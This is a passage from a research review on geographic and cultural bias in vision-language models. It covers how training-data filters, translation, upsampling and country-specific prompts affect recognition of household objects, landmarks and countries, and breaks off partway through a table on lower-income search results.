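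The answer options affect the regions' ranking as well as their scores. Central America ranks last when models answer freely but scores above average when they choose among similar countries. One possible reason is that a model answering freely can fall back on a popular country, which a short list of options often leaves out.

All the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. This can make them seem better at recognising a region than they are. Suppose a test has 100 photographs from each of five countries, including India. A model answers "India" for 90 of the Indian photographs and for 40 from each of the other countries. Its accuracy for India is 90%, but only 36% of its 250 "India" answers are correct. South Asia's high score may partly reflect this overuse, since the models also labelled many photographs from Africa and rural South America as India. Kadiyala and colleagues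 conclude that the bias favours a few heavily represented countries rather than the West in general.

The strongest recent models are good at finding where an outdoor photograph was taken. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, tested current models on 52 photographs that had never appeared online, so the models could not have learned the answers from the web. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the true location, and several placed at least 10 within one kilometre. The sample is too small to compare the models' accuracy across countries.

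A model that knows where a photograph of a famous landmark was taken often recognises the landmark too. De Leon's team asked chat models which of four parts of the Philippines each heritage site was in, once giving the site's name and once its photograph. Every model did worse with the photograph. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped least, from 91.2% to 83.6%, and two models lost 24 points. Gemini's errors with photographs came mainly from mistaking the site for another one, so in this test it usually had to recognise the building to locate it.

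The link is much weaker for ordinary objects. In the Country211 test, models did best on pictures with building exteriors or text in the local language. A model could read a Vietnamese shop sign, answer "Vietnam" and still call the dish on the table "noodle soup". It could also name the dish correctly but fail to identify the restaurant's location as Paris. SigLIP 2's results on GeoDE also differed between the two tasks, with much higher accuracy for objects than for countries. Bellingcat's results are therefore impressive evidence that models can find places, but weak evidence of whether the same models can tell a bayong from a basket.

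### Which objects get into the tests

Most of these tests favour things that a country is known for. Pranav's team chose dishes such as chilli crab and Hainanese chicken rice for Singapore, and Bhatia's keywords came from a collection of statements about cultures. Few websites explain the grater or washing tub in an ordinary kitchen, so such tools are less likely to be included. Test makers also have to find a picture of each item online, usually by searching for its name, which favours objects that are named in captions. Models are most likely to have learned those objects, so scores for everyday regional tools could be considerably lower.

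Country labels are also a problem. Batik cloth belongs to both Indonesia and Malaysia, so a model may recognise the cloth but name the country that isn't the listed answer. The Rice-VL score gives partial credit for a neighbouring country, which is a reasonable compromise, but a test with only one accepted answer would count the response as an error.

Models may also have seen the test pictures during training, since the Philippine photographs come mostly from Wikimedia Commons and the museum pictures from public collections. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4.1 mini to identify the exact object in each of the 750 photographs. It offered an identification for 16, and the team could confirm only three. The model therefore seems to have memorised very few individual objects, though it may have learned from the pictures in less obvious ways. It evidently used the photographs,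 since it named the right culture for 60.3% of objects from the photograph alone, compared with 31.5% when given the museum and title but no photograph.

The heritage and museum tests are recent, but they leave out the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. De Leon's team used the smaller, cheaper versions, and Jiang's team did the same for Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from the same period can differ widely, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead of more than 23 points on the hard Philippine questions shows. A low score for GPT-5.4 mini therefore does not reliably show how well the best available model would do.

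### Evidence from people who use the descriptions

Blind people use apps that describe photographs, and often can't check the description by looking. One participant interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) used Microsoft's Seeing AI to identify a printed T-shirt, and the app described the cultural dress on it as an animal. Participants knew that such apps make mistakes, and some used them mainly when little was at stake.

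In a later study of public art, *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet described artworks from single photographs. Blind and low-vision participants found many of the descriptions satisfactory. The researchers judged the descriptions relatively accurate but warned that unnoticed errors could misrepresent a culture.

These studies show how errors affect people, but don't measure how often errors occur with regional objects. Field studies of such apps outside Western countries appear to be scarce, although users there may encounter the most objects that models can't name. Experienced users learn how far to trust an app by trying it on things they already know. A blind person in Manila could test one on dishes from their own kitchen, but that would reveal little about how accurately it describes an unfamiliar shrine.

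## Experiments that change the training data

A chat model that can't name a shrine in Manila probably fails because its training captions seldom mentioned the city's shrines. Tests on finished models can't prove this. CLIP and SigLIP 2, for example, differ in data, size, training method and length of training, and any of these could explain why one recognises more stoves than the other. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data and give them the same tests.

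Two such models will still score slightly differently, because training begins from random numbers and takes the image-caption pairs in random order. If a team trains only one model on each dataset, chance could explain a one-point difference in their scores. Training several models on each dataset, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"), shows how much the scores vary by chance. Few teams do this because it multiplies the computation required.

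### One dataset in three versions

Pouget and colleagues did it for the most direct test of the English-only filter. They trained SigLIP models of the same small size on three versions of WebLI:

- **English-only:** the pairs with English captions
- **Global:** pairs in all languages, with their original captions
- **Translated:** the same pairs as the global version, with every non-English caption machine-translated into English

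The team trained nine models, using three seeds for each version. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs, counting repeats, which took 3.3 days on 256 of Google's chips. The team tested the models on Dollar Street, GeoDE, MaRVL, and 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose MaRVL's pictures and concepts. The team also used two standard tests, ImageNet and COCO. In the COCO test, a model must match a photograph to its English caption, or a caption to its photograph.

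| Test | English-only | Global | Translated | Translated minus English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% | +5.62 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% | +1.66 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | +1.44 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% | +1.02 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | −2.13 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% | −5.28 |
| COCO, finding the photograph | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% | −5.13 |

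All the differences in the last column are statistically significant at the 95% level. The English-only filter therefore causes some of the errors on photographs from around the world. It also improves results on ImageNet and COCO, the tests that developers most often report, so a team that checked only those two would conclude that the filter was an improvement.

The household gains are small. If the Dollar Street test used the 4,307 photographs that the team set aside for testing, a gain of 1.44 points is about 62 photographs. The repeated runs make it unlikely that the gain came from random variation in training, but they don't show how much it would vary with photographs of other homes.

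Without translation, the household gains almost disappear. The global version raised accuracy by 0.30 points on Dollar Street and 0.18 on GeoDE, both too little to distinguish from chance. This is probably because the tests use English class names. A model trained on the Kenyan potter's photograph with its Swahili caption learns to connect the picture with "jiko", but the test uses the word "stove". If the caption reads "clay stove", the model learns to connect the picture with "stove". Translation matters less for landmarks because a name like "Milad" often looks much the same in several languages, and the untranslated data gave a gain of 2.3 points on them.

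All the models trained on the same number of pairs, so each caption from a Turkish or Japanese page replaced one from an English page. This explains the losses, because COCO's photographs and captions resemble the English web more than the rest of the web.

### How much of the income gap the filter explains

The English-only model named the object in 29.9% of the photographs from the poorest homes on Dollar Street and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points.

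Part of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy for rich homes. Pouget and colleagues report that accuracy changed most for poorer homes and fell for photographs from North America and Europe. If the four income groups are equally large and the middle two gained the average 1.44 points, the poorest group gained roughly 4.0 points and the richest lost roughly 1.1. Nearly four-fifths of the narrowing would then come from higher accuracy for the poorest homes.

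The change is also larger than the ordinary variation between models. In the later experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same gap ranged from 29.0 to 33.0 points across nine models, and changing the dataset never moved it by more than 3.5 points.

Still, removing the filter closed only about a sixth of the gap. The rest may also depend on the training data, because the global version is drawn from the web, which has few pictures of poor homes in any language. The experiment measures only the effect of one filter, and nobody has been able to build a balanced dataset at this scale to compare against.

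The gains were also limited on MaRVL, where training on translated global data improved results for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but left those for Swahili and Tamil about the same. Removing a language filter helps most where the filter had excluded a lot of data.

The global models saw pictures from more places, but they also saw more distinct pictures, and either difference could have contributed to their gains. About 35% of the web data that Wang's team later collected came from English pages. If WebLI's 10 billion images have a similar share, the English-only models saw each picture about three times and the global models saw each about once. Wang's results help to separate the two effects. For a model of the same small size, ten times as many distinct pairs from the same mix of languages raised accuracy by 4.1 points on landmarks and 0.2 on Dollar Street, and lowered it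 by 0.4 on GeoDE. Tripling the number of distinct pairs might then account for about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks, but for almost none of the household gain, which is more likely to come from what the additional pictures and captions contain.

### Global data first, English last

Pouget's team also looked for a way to keep the gains without the losses. They trained some models on one version of the data and then switched to the other, and trained others on a mixture of both from the start. The total amount of training stayed the same.

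| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only throughout | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global throughout | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Global, then English for the second half | 45.3% | 70.7% |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixture, five parts English to one part global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixture, equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

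The data used last in training have the most influence. A model trained last on English data matches the English-only model on ImageNet and keeps about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. The reverse order is worse because it loses about 2 points on ImageNet for nearly the same landmark score. Mixing the data throughout training does at least as well as switching from one kind to the other. An equal mixture keeps most of the landmark gain and loses 0.7 points on ImageNet.

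Switching takes less training than starting over, though. The team found that 50,000 steps on English data were often enough, less than a twelfth of what a new model needs. A developer with a global model can therefore make an English-leaning version with little extra training, but adding global data at the end of an English model's training doesn't recover as much.

These figures show the overall pattern but are too imprecise to rank methods that are half a point apart, because even the repeated runs on one dataset left a margin of error of 0.5 to 1.3 points on landmarks. They also cover only landmarks and ImageNet. The household gains were much smaller to begin with, and a third of 1.44 points would be hard to detect.

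### Guessing the country from ten examples

The largest differences between English and global data appeared in few-shot geo-localisation, a test that Pouget and colleagues introduced. In this test, the image encoder stays fixed, and a simple classifier learns one set of weights per place from a few labelled photographs, usually ten.

With $x_i$ for the vector of photograph $i$, and $y_i$ for a list that has a 1 for the correct place and a 0 for every other, the classifier finds the table of weights $W$ that minimises

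$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong answers on the examples, and the second keeps the weights small so that the classifier doesn't just memorise ten photographs. A single calculation gives the best weights, so the test takes little compute.

With ten examples per place, models trained on translated global data named the country of GeoDE photographs correctly 26.2% of the time, compared with 16.4% for models trained only on English data. Accuracy in naming which of six world regions a photograph came from rose from 32.0% to 41.1%, where guessing would give about 17%. On Dollar Street, accuracy in naming the country rose less, from 17.5% to 20.4%.

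Untranslated captions worked equally well here, with 26.3% for GeoDE countries. The test uses only the image encoder, which evidently learned as much about places from Swahili or Turkish captions as from translated ones. This supports the explanation above for the household results. The models trained on original captions seem to have learned the objects' visual features but not how to match them to English names.

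Leaving out text also avoids problems with labels. A photograph of a finger tagged "toothbrush" is a bad test of object naming, but it can still be useful as an example of a photograph from Malawi.

The meaning of the score is less clear, because a classifier can identify the country from the room without recognising the object. It may even recognise individual homes. Some countries have only one or a few homes on Dollar Street, so if the examples and test photographs include the same homes, a classifier could get the country right by matching two photographs of the same kitchen. For GeoDE, the team shuffled the photographs before dividing them, so one worker's pictures could appear in both the examples and the test set. The English-only and global models had the same chance to benefit, so the difference between their scores is still informative, but it may partly reflect how well each model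 matches rooms.

### Ten times more data, and what "cultural diversity" measures

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of its language. They compared 1, 10 and 100 billion image-caption pairs, with no language or quality filter. They report that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs improved results on standard tests only slightly but brought significant gains in "cultural diversity".

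They use that term for six measures: three of geo-localisation, two of household object recognition and one of landmark recognition. The table shows how many points of accuracy each measure gained when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs.

| Measure | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Dollar Street | +3.7 | +5.8 | +5.4 |
| Country, GeoDE | +0.1 | +4.5 | +2.7 |
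| Region, GeoDE | +1.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| Landmarks | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Objects, Dollar Street | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Objects, GeoDE | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

Geo-localisation improved in all nine comparisons, often by several points. Recognition of household objects improved in four of six, by an average of 0.2 points. Even for the largest model, the error rate fell only from 48.6% to 47.4% on Dollar Street and from 4.9% to 4.8% on GeoDE. Its ImageNet error fell by 0.7 points, so apart from geo-localisation, the gains on Western and worldwide tests differed little.

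The team's statistical test for the cultural measures gave a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent improvement. This is convincing for the six measures together, but the models had mostly become better at identifying where people's homes were rather than at recognising the things in them.

Geo-localisation may still be worth measuring. An encoder that distinguishes a Colombian kitchen from an Indonesian one has kept details that another may have lost, and later training could use them. Richards and colleagues sharply narrowed the regional gap by retraining only the last layer of a classifier, so an encoder can contain useful details that the classifier isn't yet using. None of these experiments tests whether encoders with better geo-localisation scores gain more from such retraining.

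The team also built its encoders into PaliGemma, a chat model from Google, to test whether the larger dataset would improve it. With one way of connecting them, the average score over the chat tests was 75.1 for 1 billion pairs, 73.7 for 10 billion and 75.3 for 100 billion, so scores did not rise steadily with dataset size. Most of those tests cover charts, documents and ordinary scenes, so they don't show whether the chat model got better at recognizing regional dishes or tools.

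### What a quality filter costs and what it saves

The CLIP filter favours English captions and Western websites, as the counts of training data showed. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects recognition by training middle-sized models on three datasets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained English pairs selected by CLIP. For the third, the team trained its own classifier on unfiltered web data to reject captions that don't fit their images. The table gives accuracy after training on 30 billion pairs, counting repeats.

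| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Objects, Dollar Street | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Objects, GeoDE | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Country, Dollar Street | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter raised scores on the two standard tests and lowered them on the other four. On Dollar Street, the income gap was 30.1 points, compared with 32.7 for random pairs, but it was smaller only because accuracy fell more for the richest homes (3.4 points) than for the poorest (0.8 points).

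Wang's team concludes that both filters hurt cultural diversity, but not every measure supports this. The other filter produced the best result on Dollar Street objects and by far the worst at identifying countries and landmarks. Anyone who chose between the three datasets by geo-localisation would have rejected the one whose model recognised the most household objects. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that geo-localisation is a poor substitute for a test of object recognition. It is unclear why this filter did so badly on landmarks, but it may have discarded captions that consist mainly of a place name.

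Filtering helps most when computing time is limited. After only 1 billion training pairs, the CLIP-filtered model led the model trained on random pairs by 3.5 points on ImageNet, 4.4 on landmarks and 1.0 on Dollar Street. It trailed by 0.7 on GeoDE objects and by 4.0 on naming the country of Dollar Street photographs. Its lead on landmarks lasted until 20 billion pairs, and it fell behind only at the final measurement. A model that will see each pair at most once learns more from captions that match their pictures. With longer training, a model can learn despite mismatched captions, and it benefits from the material that the filter would have removed.

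Most teams can't train on 30 billion pairs, so a CLIP filter may well give them a better model, even for landmarks around the world. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the team trained only one model per dataset and several of the differences are only a point or two. The team also didn't test a CLIP-filtered dataset in many languages.

### Showing rare languages more often

In a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, Swahili accounted for only 0.046% and Telugu for 0.036%. Wang and colleagues raised these and five other underrepresented languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew and Maori) to 1% of the training pairs each and left the rest of the mix as it was.

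This worked very well for the languages themselves in the middle-sized model trained on the full dataset. Given a photograph, the model found the right Swahili caption 34.2% of the time, up from 20.5%. Its average for languages with plenty of data hardly changed.

Object recognition accuracy fell slightly, from 51.0% to 50.8% on Dollar Street and from 95.1% to 94.6% on GeoDE. On GeoDE's African photographs, it fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. Average accuracy on both benchmarks also fell with the two smaller datasets. However, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on landmarks and by 4.5 points on GeoDE countries.

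Upsampling repeats existing pictures without adding new ones. At a 1% share, training used each of the 46 million Swahili pairs about 22 times. The 1-billion-pair dataset would contain only about 460,000 Swahili pairs, and at the same share training would use each more than 2,000 times. The captions also stayed in Swahili while the tests used English class names, the same mismatch that made untranslated data ineffective in Pouget's experiment. Translating the rare-language captions before upsampling them would be a natural next step.

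### Translating before filtering

The two main studies are not fully independent. Pouget's and Wang's teams both worked at Google DeepMind and share three researchers. Both trained SigLIP models on WebLI, a private dataset, and used largely the same tests. If WebLI had some peculiarity, or a label list suited one kind of caption, both studies could contain the same error. Wang and colleagues point out that their pairs come from public web pages, so another group could collect something similar, but few groups could collect 100 billion pairs.

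Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, ran a much smaller experiment on public data. They took 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's pool and translated every caption into English with NLLB, an open model that covers 200 languages. They then filtered the pairs with a network that scores how well image and caption match, and trained small CLIP models, each taking about eight hours on eight graphics cards.

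| Training data | Distinct pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| All languages, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Filtered originals and filtered translations together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

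Translation alone made the model worse because it garbles some captions. For example, a Romanian advertisement for a double bed was translated as "bedroom floor". Translation helped only when it was done before filtering. The filtering network had been trained mainly on English captions and gave low scores to good captions in other languages. When the network scored English translations instead, pairs from non-English pages rose from 42% to 57% of those it kept. A quality filter can therefore be useful without favouring English pages so heavily, if it scores all captions in the same language.

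Africa had the lowest accuracy of any region in GeoDE. In a comparison that kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs each time, translating captions before filtering raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 for African photographs. General variety in the data explains the larger African gain better than pictures from Africa do, because African languages made up only a small part of the data and Europe had the second-largest gain. The African score also had the most room to improve.

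To separate the effect of the new pictures from that of their captions, the team kept the pictures but replaced the translated captions with ones from BLIP-2, a captioning model. Accuracy in the worst GeoDE region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%. The human-written text seems to matter as well as the pictures, though BLIP-2 may describe unfamiliar scenes badly.

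Unlike in Pouget's experiment, ImageNet accuracy rose here. The supply of English pairs probably explains much of the difference. Each model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, so the English-only model went through its 16 million pairs eight times, and more variety from any source was useful. Google's English data, by contrast, contained billions of pairs. Filtering also seems to reduce the trade-off between ImageNet and Dollar Street accuracy. When Pouget's team applied a quality filter trained on global data, using translated global pairs lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.64 points and raised Dollar Street accuracy by 2.23. They trained just one model on each filtered dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

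### Have newer recipes removed the trade-off?

Chuang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, set out to train on the whole web without losing accuracy in English. Their MetaCLIP 2 identifies each caption's language and looks for words from a list in that language, drawn from Wikipedia and WordNet. It then removes some of the image-caption pairs that match common words, so that these don't dominate the training data. It doesn't translate captions or use a CLIP filter.

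The cut-off for "common" has to suit the language. A word with 50,000 matches might be ordinary in English but among the most frequent in Swahili. The team set a separate cut-off for each language so that rare words make up about 6% of matches in each one. In a trial with a small model, accuracy on ImageNet was 61.1% with a single cut-off for all languages and 64.7% with separate cut-offs. A model trained only on English reached 67.5%, so separate cut-offs recovered about half of the accuracy lost by training on many languages.

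The rest of the solution was a larger model and longer training. These are the results for the larger of its two main encoders.

| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |
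| Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |

The worldwide model scored 0.9 points below the English model on ImageNet when both were trained on the same number of pairs, and 0.9 points above it when trained on 2.3 times as many. About 44% of the worldwide pairs were in English, so the longer run included as many English pairs as the English model was trained on, plus the pairs in other languages. With a smaller encoder, the worldwide model still scored 0.7 points below the English model after the longer run.

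Newer recipes can therefore remove the trade-off, but they require a larger model and more than twice as much training. Chuang and colleagues didn't report an English model trained on 29 billion pairs, which would show how well the same amount of training works without the other languages. Such a model might do better than the worldwide model on ImageNet, but it would be unlikely to close a gap of 16 points on landmarks.

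The landmark result is the best confirmation of Google's findings, because it comes from another company, other data and another method. At equal training, worldwide data added 13 points. The household results confirm them in a less welcome way. Worldwide data added nothing to top-1 accuracy on Dollar Street and 0.9 points on GeoDE, and the longer run lost the GeoDE gain again. (The Dollar Street scores are well below Google's for comparable models, so the two teams must have set up the test differently, and only comparisons within the table are safe.)

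Accuracy on Dollar Street changes little even when the training data changes drastically. The model trained without English pairs lost 9 points on ImageNet but only 1.5 on Dollar Street. One possible reason is that none of these datasets has many pictures of the kinds of home where models fail, whatever the language of the captions. Another is that many of the remaining errors come from labels that describe an object's use, which no amount of web data would correct. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they vary the mix of languages but not the share of pictures from poor homes.

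Google instead trained its newer model, SigLIP 2, mostly on English pages (90%). It did better in English than mSigLIP, an earlier model trained on many languages, but somewhat worse in other languages. Tschannen and colleagues compared versions of the same size and found 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet for SigLIP 2 and 80.8% for mSigLIP. In a test with captions in 36 languages, SigLIP 2 found the right caption for 57.5% of photographs and mSigLIP for 62.8%. Developers evidently still see a reason to favour English data when they want the best English scores from a model of a given size.

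SigLIP 2 recognized objects from around the world better than mSigLIP did, despite training on more English. In tests by Chuang's team, it led by 0.7 points on Dollar Street, 0.7 on GeoDE and 3.2 on landmarks. But SigLIP 2 had also learned to write captions and to fill in hidden parts of images, and either kind of training could have outweighed the effect of the data. To test this, Google would have to train a model with SigLIP 2's methods on mSigLIP's mix of languages.

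## Corrections with added images, prompts and fine-tuning

Researchers can try to correct an existing model instead of training a new one. They can add photographs and retrain a small part of the model, reword the class names, or adjust the model's weights with some extra training. These corrections can raise a test score without improving recognition much, either because the model learns the style of the test photographs or because accuracy rises for one group but falls for another.

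### Adding commissioned photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues built GeoDE as a test, but they also tried it as training data. They took an image network that had learned from unlabelled photographs, kept it fixed, and trained only a final layer that turns the network's vectors into class names. One version of this layer learned from 38,353 ImageNet photographs. The other learned from 8,533 of those ImageNet photographs and 29,820 from GeoDE, 4,970 from each region. The total was the same, so the second version had no advantage in quantity. The GeoDE photographs cost about $32,000.

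| Test photographs | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| GeoDE, East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| GeoDE, all regions | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |
| Dollar Street, 13 shared classes | 60% | 69% | 9 |

Every region gained, and the gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE fell from 7.2 to 3.3 points. The gain on Dollar Street was 9 points, less than half the gain on GeoDE. The GeoDE test photographs came from the same app and the same instructions as the added training photographs, so the new layer could learn how GeoDE's photographs look and what its labels cover. The added photographs gave it no such information about Dollar Street. The Dollar Street gain is therefore a better guide to how the classifier would do on photographs from other sources, although the two tests also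 differ in their classes.

The gain on Dollar Street varied by class. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins, from 89% to 85% for stoves and from 80% to 78% for medicine. GeoDE's narrow definition of a stove may be why its photographs didn't help with Dollar Street's stoves. The average gain, with every class weighted equally, is about 7 points. The team didn't break the Dollar Street results down by income, so it isn't clear whether the poorest homes benefited.

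To separate the effect of regional content from that of photographic style, the team added photographs from one region at a time and tested the classifier on that region and on Europe. GeoDE's African photographs, for example, have the same style as its European ones but show African objects. Accuracy rose in both places, but more in the region that supplied the photographs. Style alone should have helped both equally, so the regional content also contributed. The gains hadn't levelled off when the photographs ran out.

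This control may overstate the regional effect. If the team divided the photographs at random, one worker's pictures could appear in both the training and test sets, which would improve results only for that worker's region. The classes that gained most also varied little by region. Spices, dustbins and cleaning equipment were among the top five in all five regions outside Europe, and CLIP had classified these poorly in every region. Much of the improvement probably came from learning which objects these labels cover in GeoDE. The gain for religious buildings in East Asia, the largest of any class there, fits a regional explanation better.

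### Choosing which countries to photograph

Photographs cost about a dollar each, so it makes sense to commission the most useful ones first. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the combinations of topic and country that differ most from common training data. Pooling GeoDE and Dollar Street gave them 1,501 combinations, such as toothbrushes in Malawi, with at least ten photographs each. They compared the average image vector for each combination with the average for the same topic in about 103,000 images from ImageNet and LAION.

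The vectors came from three models, including CLIP. A combination went on the list only if its similarity was below average for all three, which left 422. Taking 100 photographs for each of these would cost about $46,000, compared with $162,000 for all 1,501. But another 3,329 combinations could not be compared because they had fewer than ten photographs each, and these may need new photographs even more.

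A low similarity score doesn't always mean the objects look different. The list includes spices and ceilings in the United States, because the web pictures show spices in market baskets and ceilings in public buildings, while the household photographs show small jars and private rooms. Identical toothbrushes can also get a low score if one family keeps them in a bathroom and another ties them to a tree.

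Ignat and colleagues also tested whether photographs from one country can replace those from another. For each topic, they picked a country at random and trained a classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Accuracy was 91.1% with all the training photographs from the chosen countries. They then replaced some or all of these with other images of the same topic. Photographs from countries where the topic looked similar worked better than web images or photographs from countries where it looked different. When half or more of the originals were replaced, web images and dissimilar photographs could do worse than adding nothing in their place.

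Neighbouring countries aren't necessarily the best substitutes. Across all pairs of countries, the correlation between geographic distance and visual similarity was −0.01. Tunisia's photographs looked more like Bolivia's than Austria's, but there were only 37 photographs from Bolivia and 11 from Austria, so that example could reflect a few homes.

The experiment's main weakness is that its training and test photographs came from the same two collections. These collections are easy to tell apart by style, so a "similar" country may often be one whose photographs come from the same collection. The experiment supports choosing photographs by appearance instead of location, but showing that this improves recognition more widely would require a test on a third collection.

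### Rewriting a class name for a country

Changing the text takes even fewer resources, because the model and its training data stay the same. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) tested two additions to CLIP's class names: the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi", and visual descriptions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The team gave GPT-3 an example description of a Japanese bathtub (short, deep, square and possibly wooden) and asked for similar descriptions of each class in each country.

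CLIP compares the photograph with every description of a class, and the class's score is the average:

$$s(c, I, g) = \frac{1}{|D_g(c)|}\sum_{d \in D_g(c)} \phi(I, d)$$

Here $D_g(c)$ is the set of descriptions of class $c$ in country $g$, and $\phi(I,d)$ is CLIP's score for image $I$ and description $d$.

The Kenyan potter's stove, which scored slightly higher as a flowerpot with plain class names, shows how this could change an answer. Suppose the new descriptions for Kenya give these invented scores:

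| "A photo of a stove in Kenya which..." | Score | "A photo of a flowerpot in Kenya which..." | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is made of clay | 0.27 | is made of clay | 0.25 |
| is round | 0.25 | is round | 0.24 |
| burns charcoal | 0.23 | has drainage holes | 0.21 |
| has a metal grate | 0.21 | holds a plant | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **Average** | **0.225** |

"Stove" now scores highest. Clay and roundness fit both classes, so the other descriptions matter too, and the model could still label a photograph "flowerpot" if the grate and the charcoal are hidden.

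The gains on Dollar Street were modest. The table gives top-1 accuracy for a medium-sized CLIP model choosing among 95 classes, with each class counting equally.

| Text for each class | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% |
| General descriptions, no country | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Country name | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
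| Country name and descriptions for that country | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% |

Compared with plain class names, the full method added 3.9 points in Africa, lost 0.4 in the Americas, and narrowed the gap between Europe and Africa from 17.4 to 14.7 points. But general descriptions that mention no country produced about half of the African gain and all of the Asian one, so geographic knowledge itself helped less than these figures suggest. Compared with the general descriptions, the full method improved results in 48 of 63 countries and worsened them in the other 15.

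Buettner and colleagues repeated the test on GeoNet's photographs from the United States and Asia. Country-specific descriptions raised accuracy on the Asian photographs from 50.2% to 52.5%, and general descriptions raised it to 52.2%. Better descriptions evidently help on more than one collection, but the case for making them country-specific is weaker on GeoNet, where the objects may differ less between countries.

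### Prompts that don't need the country

Choosing the right country's descriptions requires knowing where a photograph was taken. A phone can often supply its location, but many web images have no location data. Buettner's team also developed a version that works without this data.

In this version, a "soft prompt" replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. The team trained these vectors briefly on 16 European photographs per class from Dollar Street. A penalty kept each class's text vector close to the average of its descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe, so that the prompt wouldn't fit European homes too closely.

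Accuracy on African photographs was 46.9% with plain class names, 53.9% with an ordinary soft prompt and 57.2% with the penalty. Training on European photographs alone added 7.0 points in Africa, and the geographic knowledge added another 3.3. As in the GeoDE experiment, most of the gain probably came from learning the collection's labels and style. The gap between high-income and low-income homes was almost the same with the ordinary soft prompt (26.8 points) as with the penalty (26.5 points).

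When the team trained new soft prompts on GeoNet's American photographs using the penalty, accuracy was 1.3 points above the best competing method's in Asia but 1.1 points below the best competitor's in the United States.

### When a prompt brings in a stereotype

GPT-3's descriptions of homes mentioned mud for 16 of 18 African countries and for none in Europe or the Americas. They mentioned balconies for 14 of 15 European countries but only two African ones. Such descriptions could help a model recognize a mud-walled house in Malawi but make a block of flats in Nairobi harder to recognize. Averaging limits the harm, because one bad description is only part of the score. Dollar Street is also an easy test of this problem, because so many of its African photographs come from poor homes. GeoDE's photographs would probably be a harder test, but the team didn't use them.

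Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, give clearer evidence of which groups do worse. They used the search test described earlier, in which a program returns as many photographs for a topic as the collection has of that topic. They translated the search text into local languages, or added a country's name or words such as "from a poor country". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct photographs found by a multilingual model related to SigLIP.

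| Change to the search text | Poorest quarter | Lower middle | Upper middle | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | −2.2 | −4.9 | −7.8 | −7.5 |
| Name of a low-income country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
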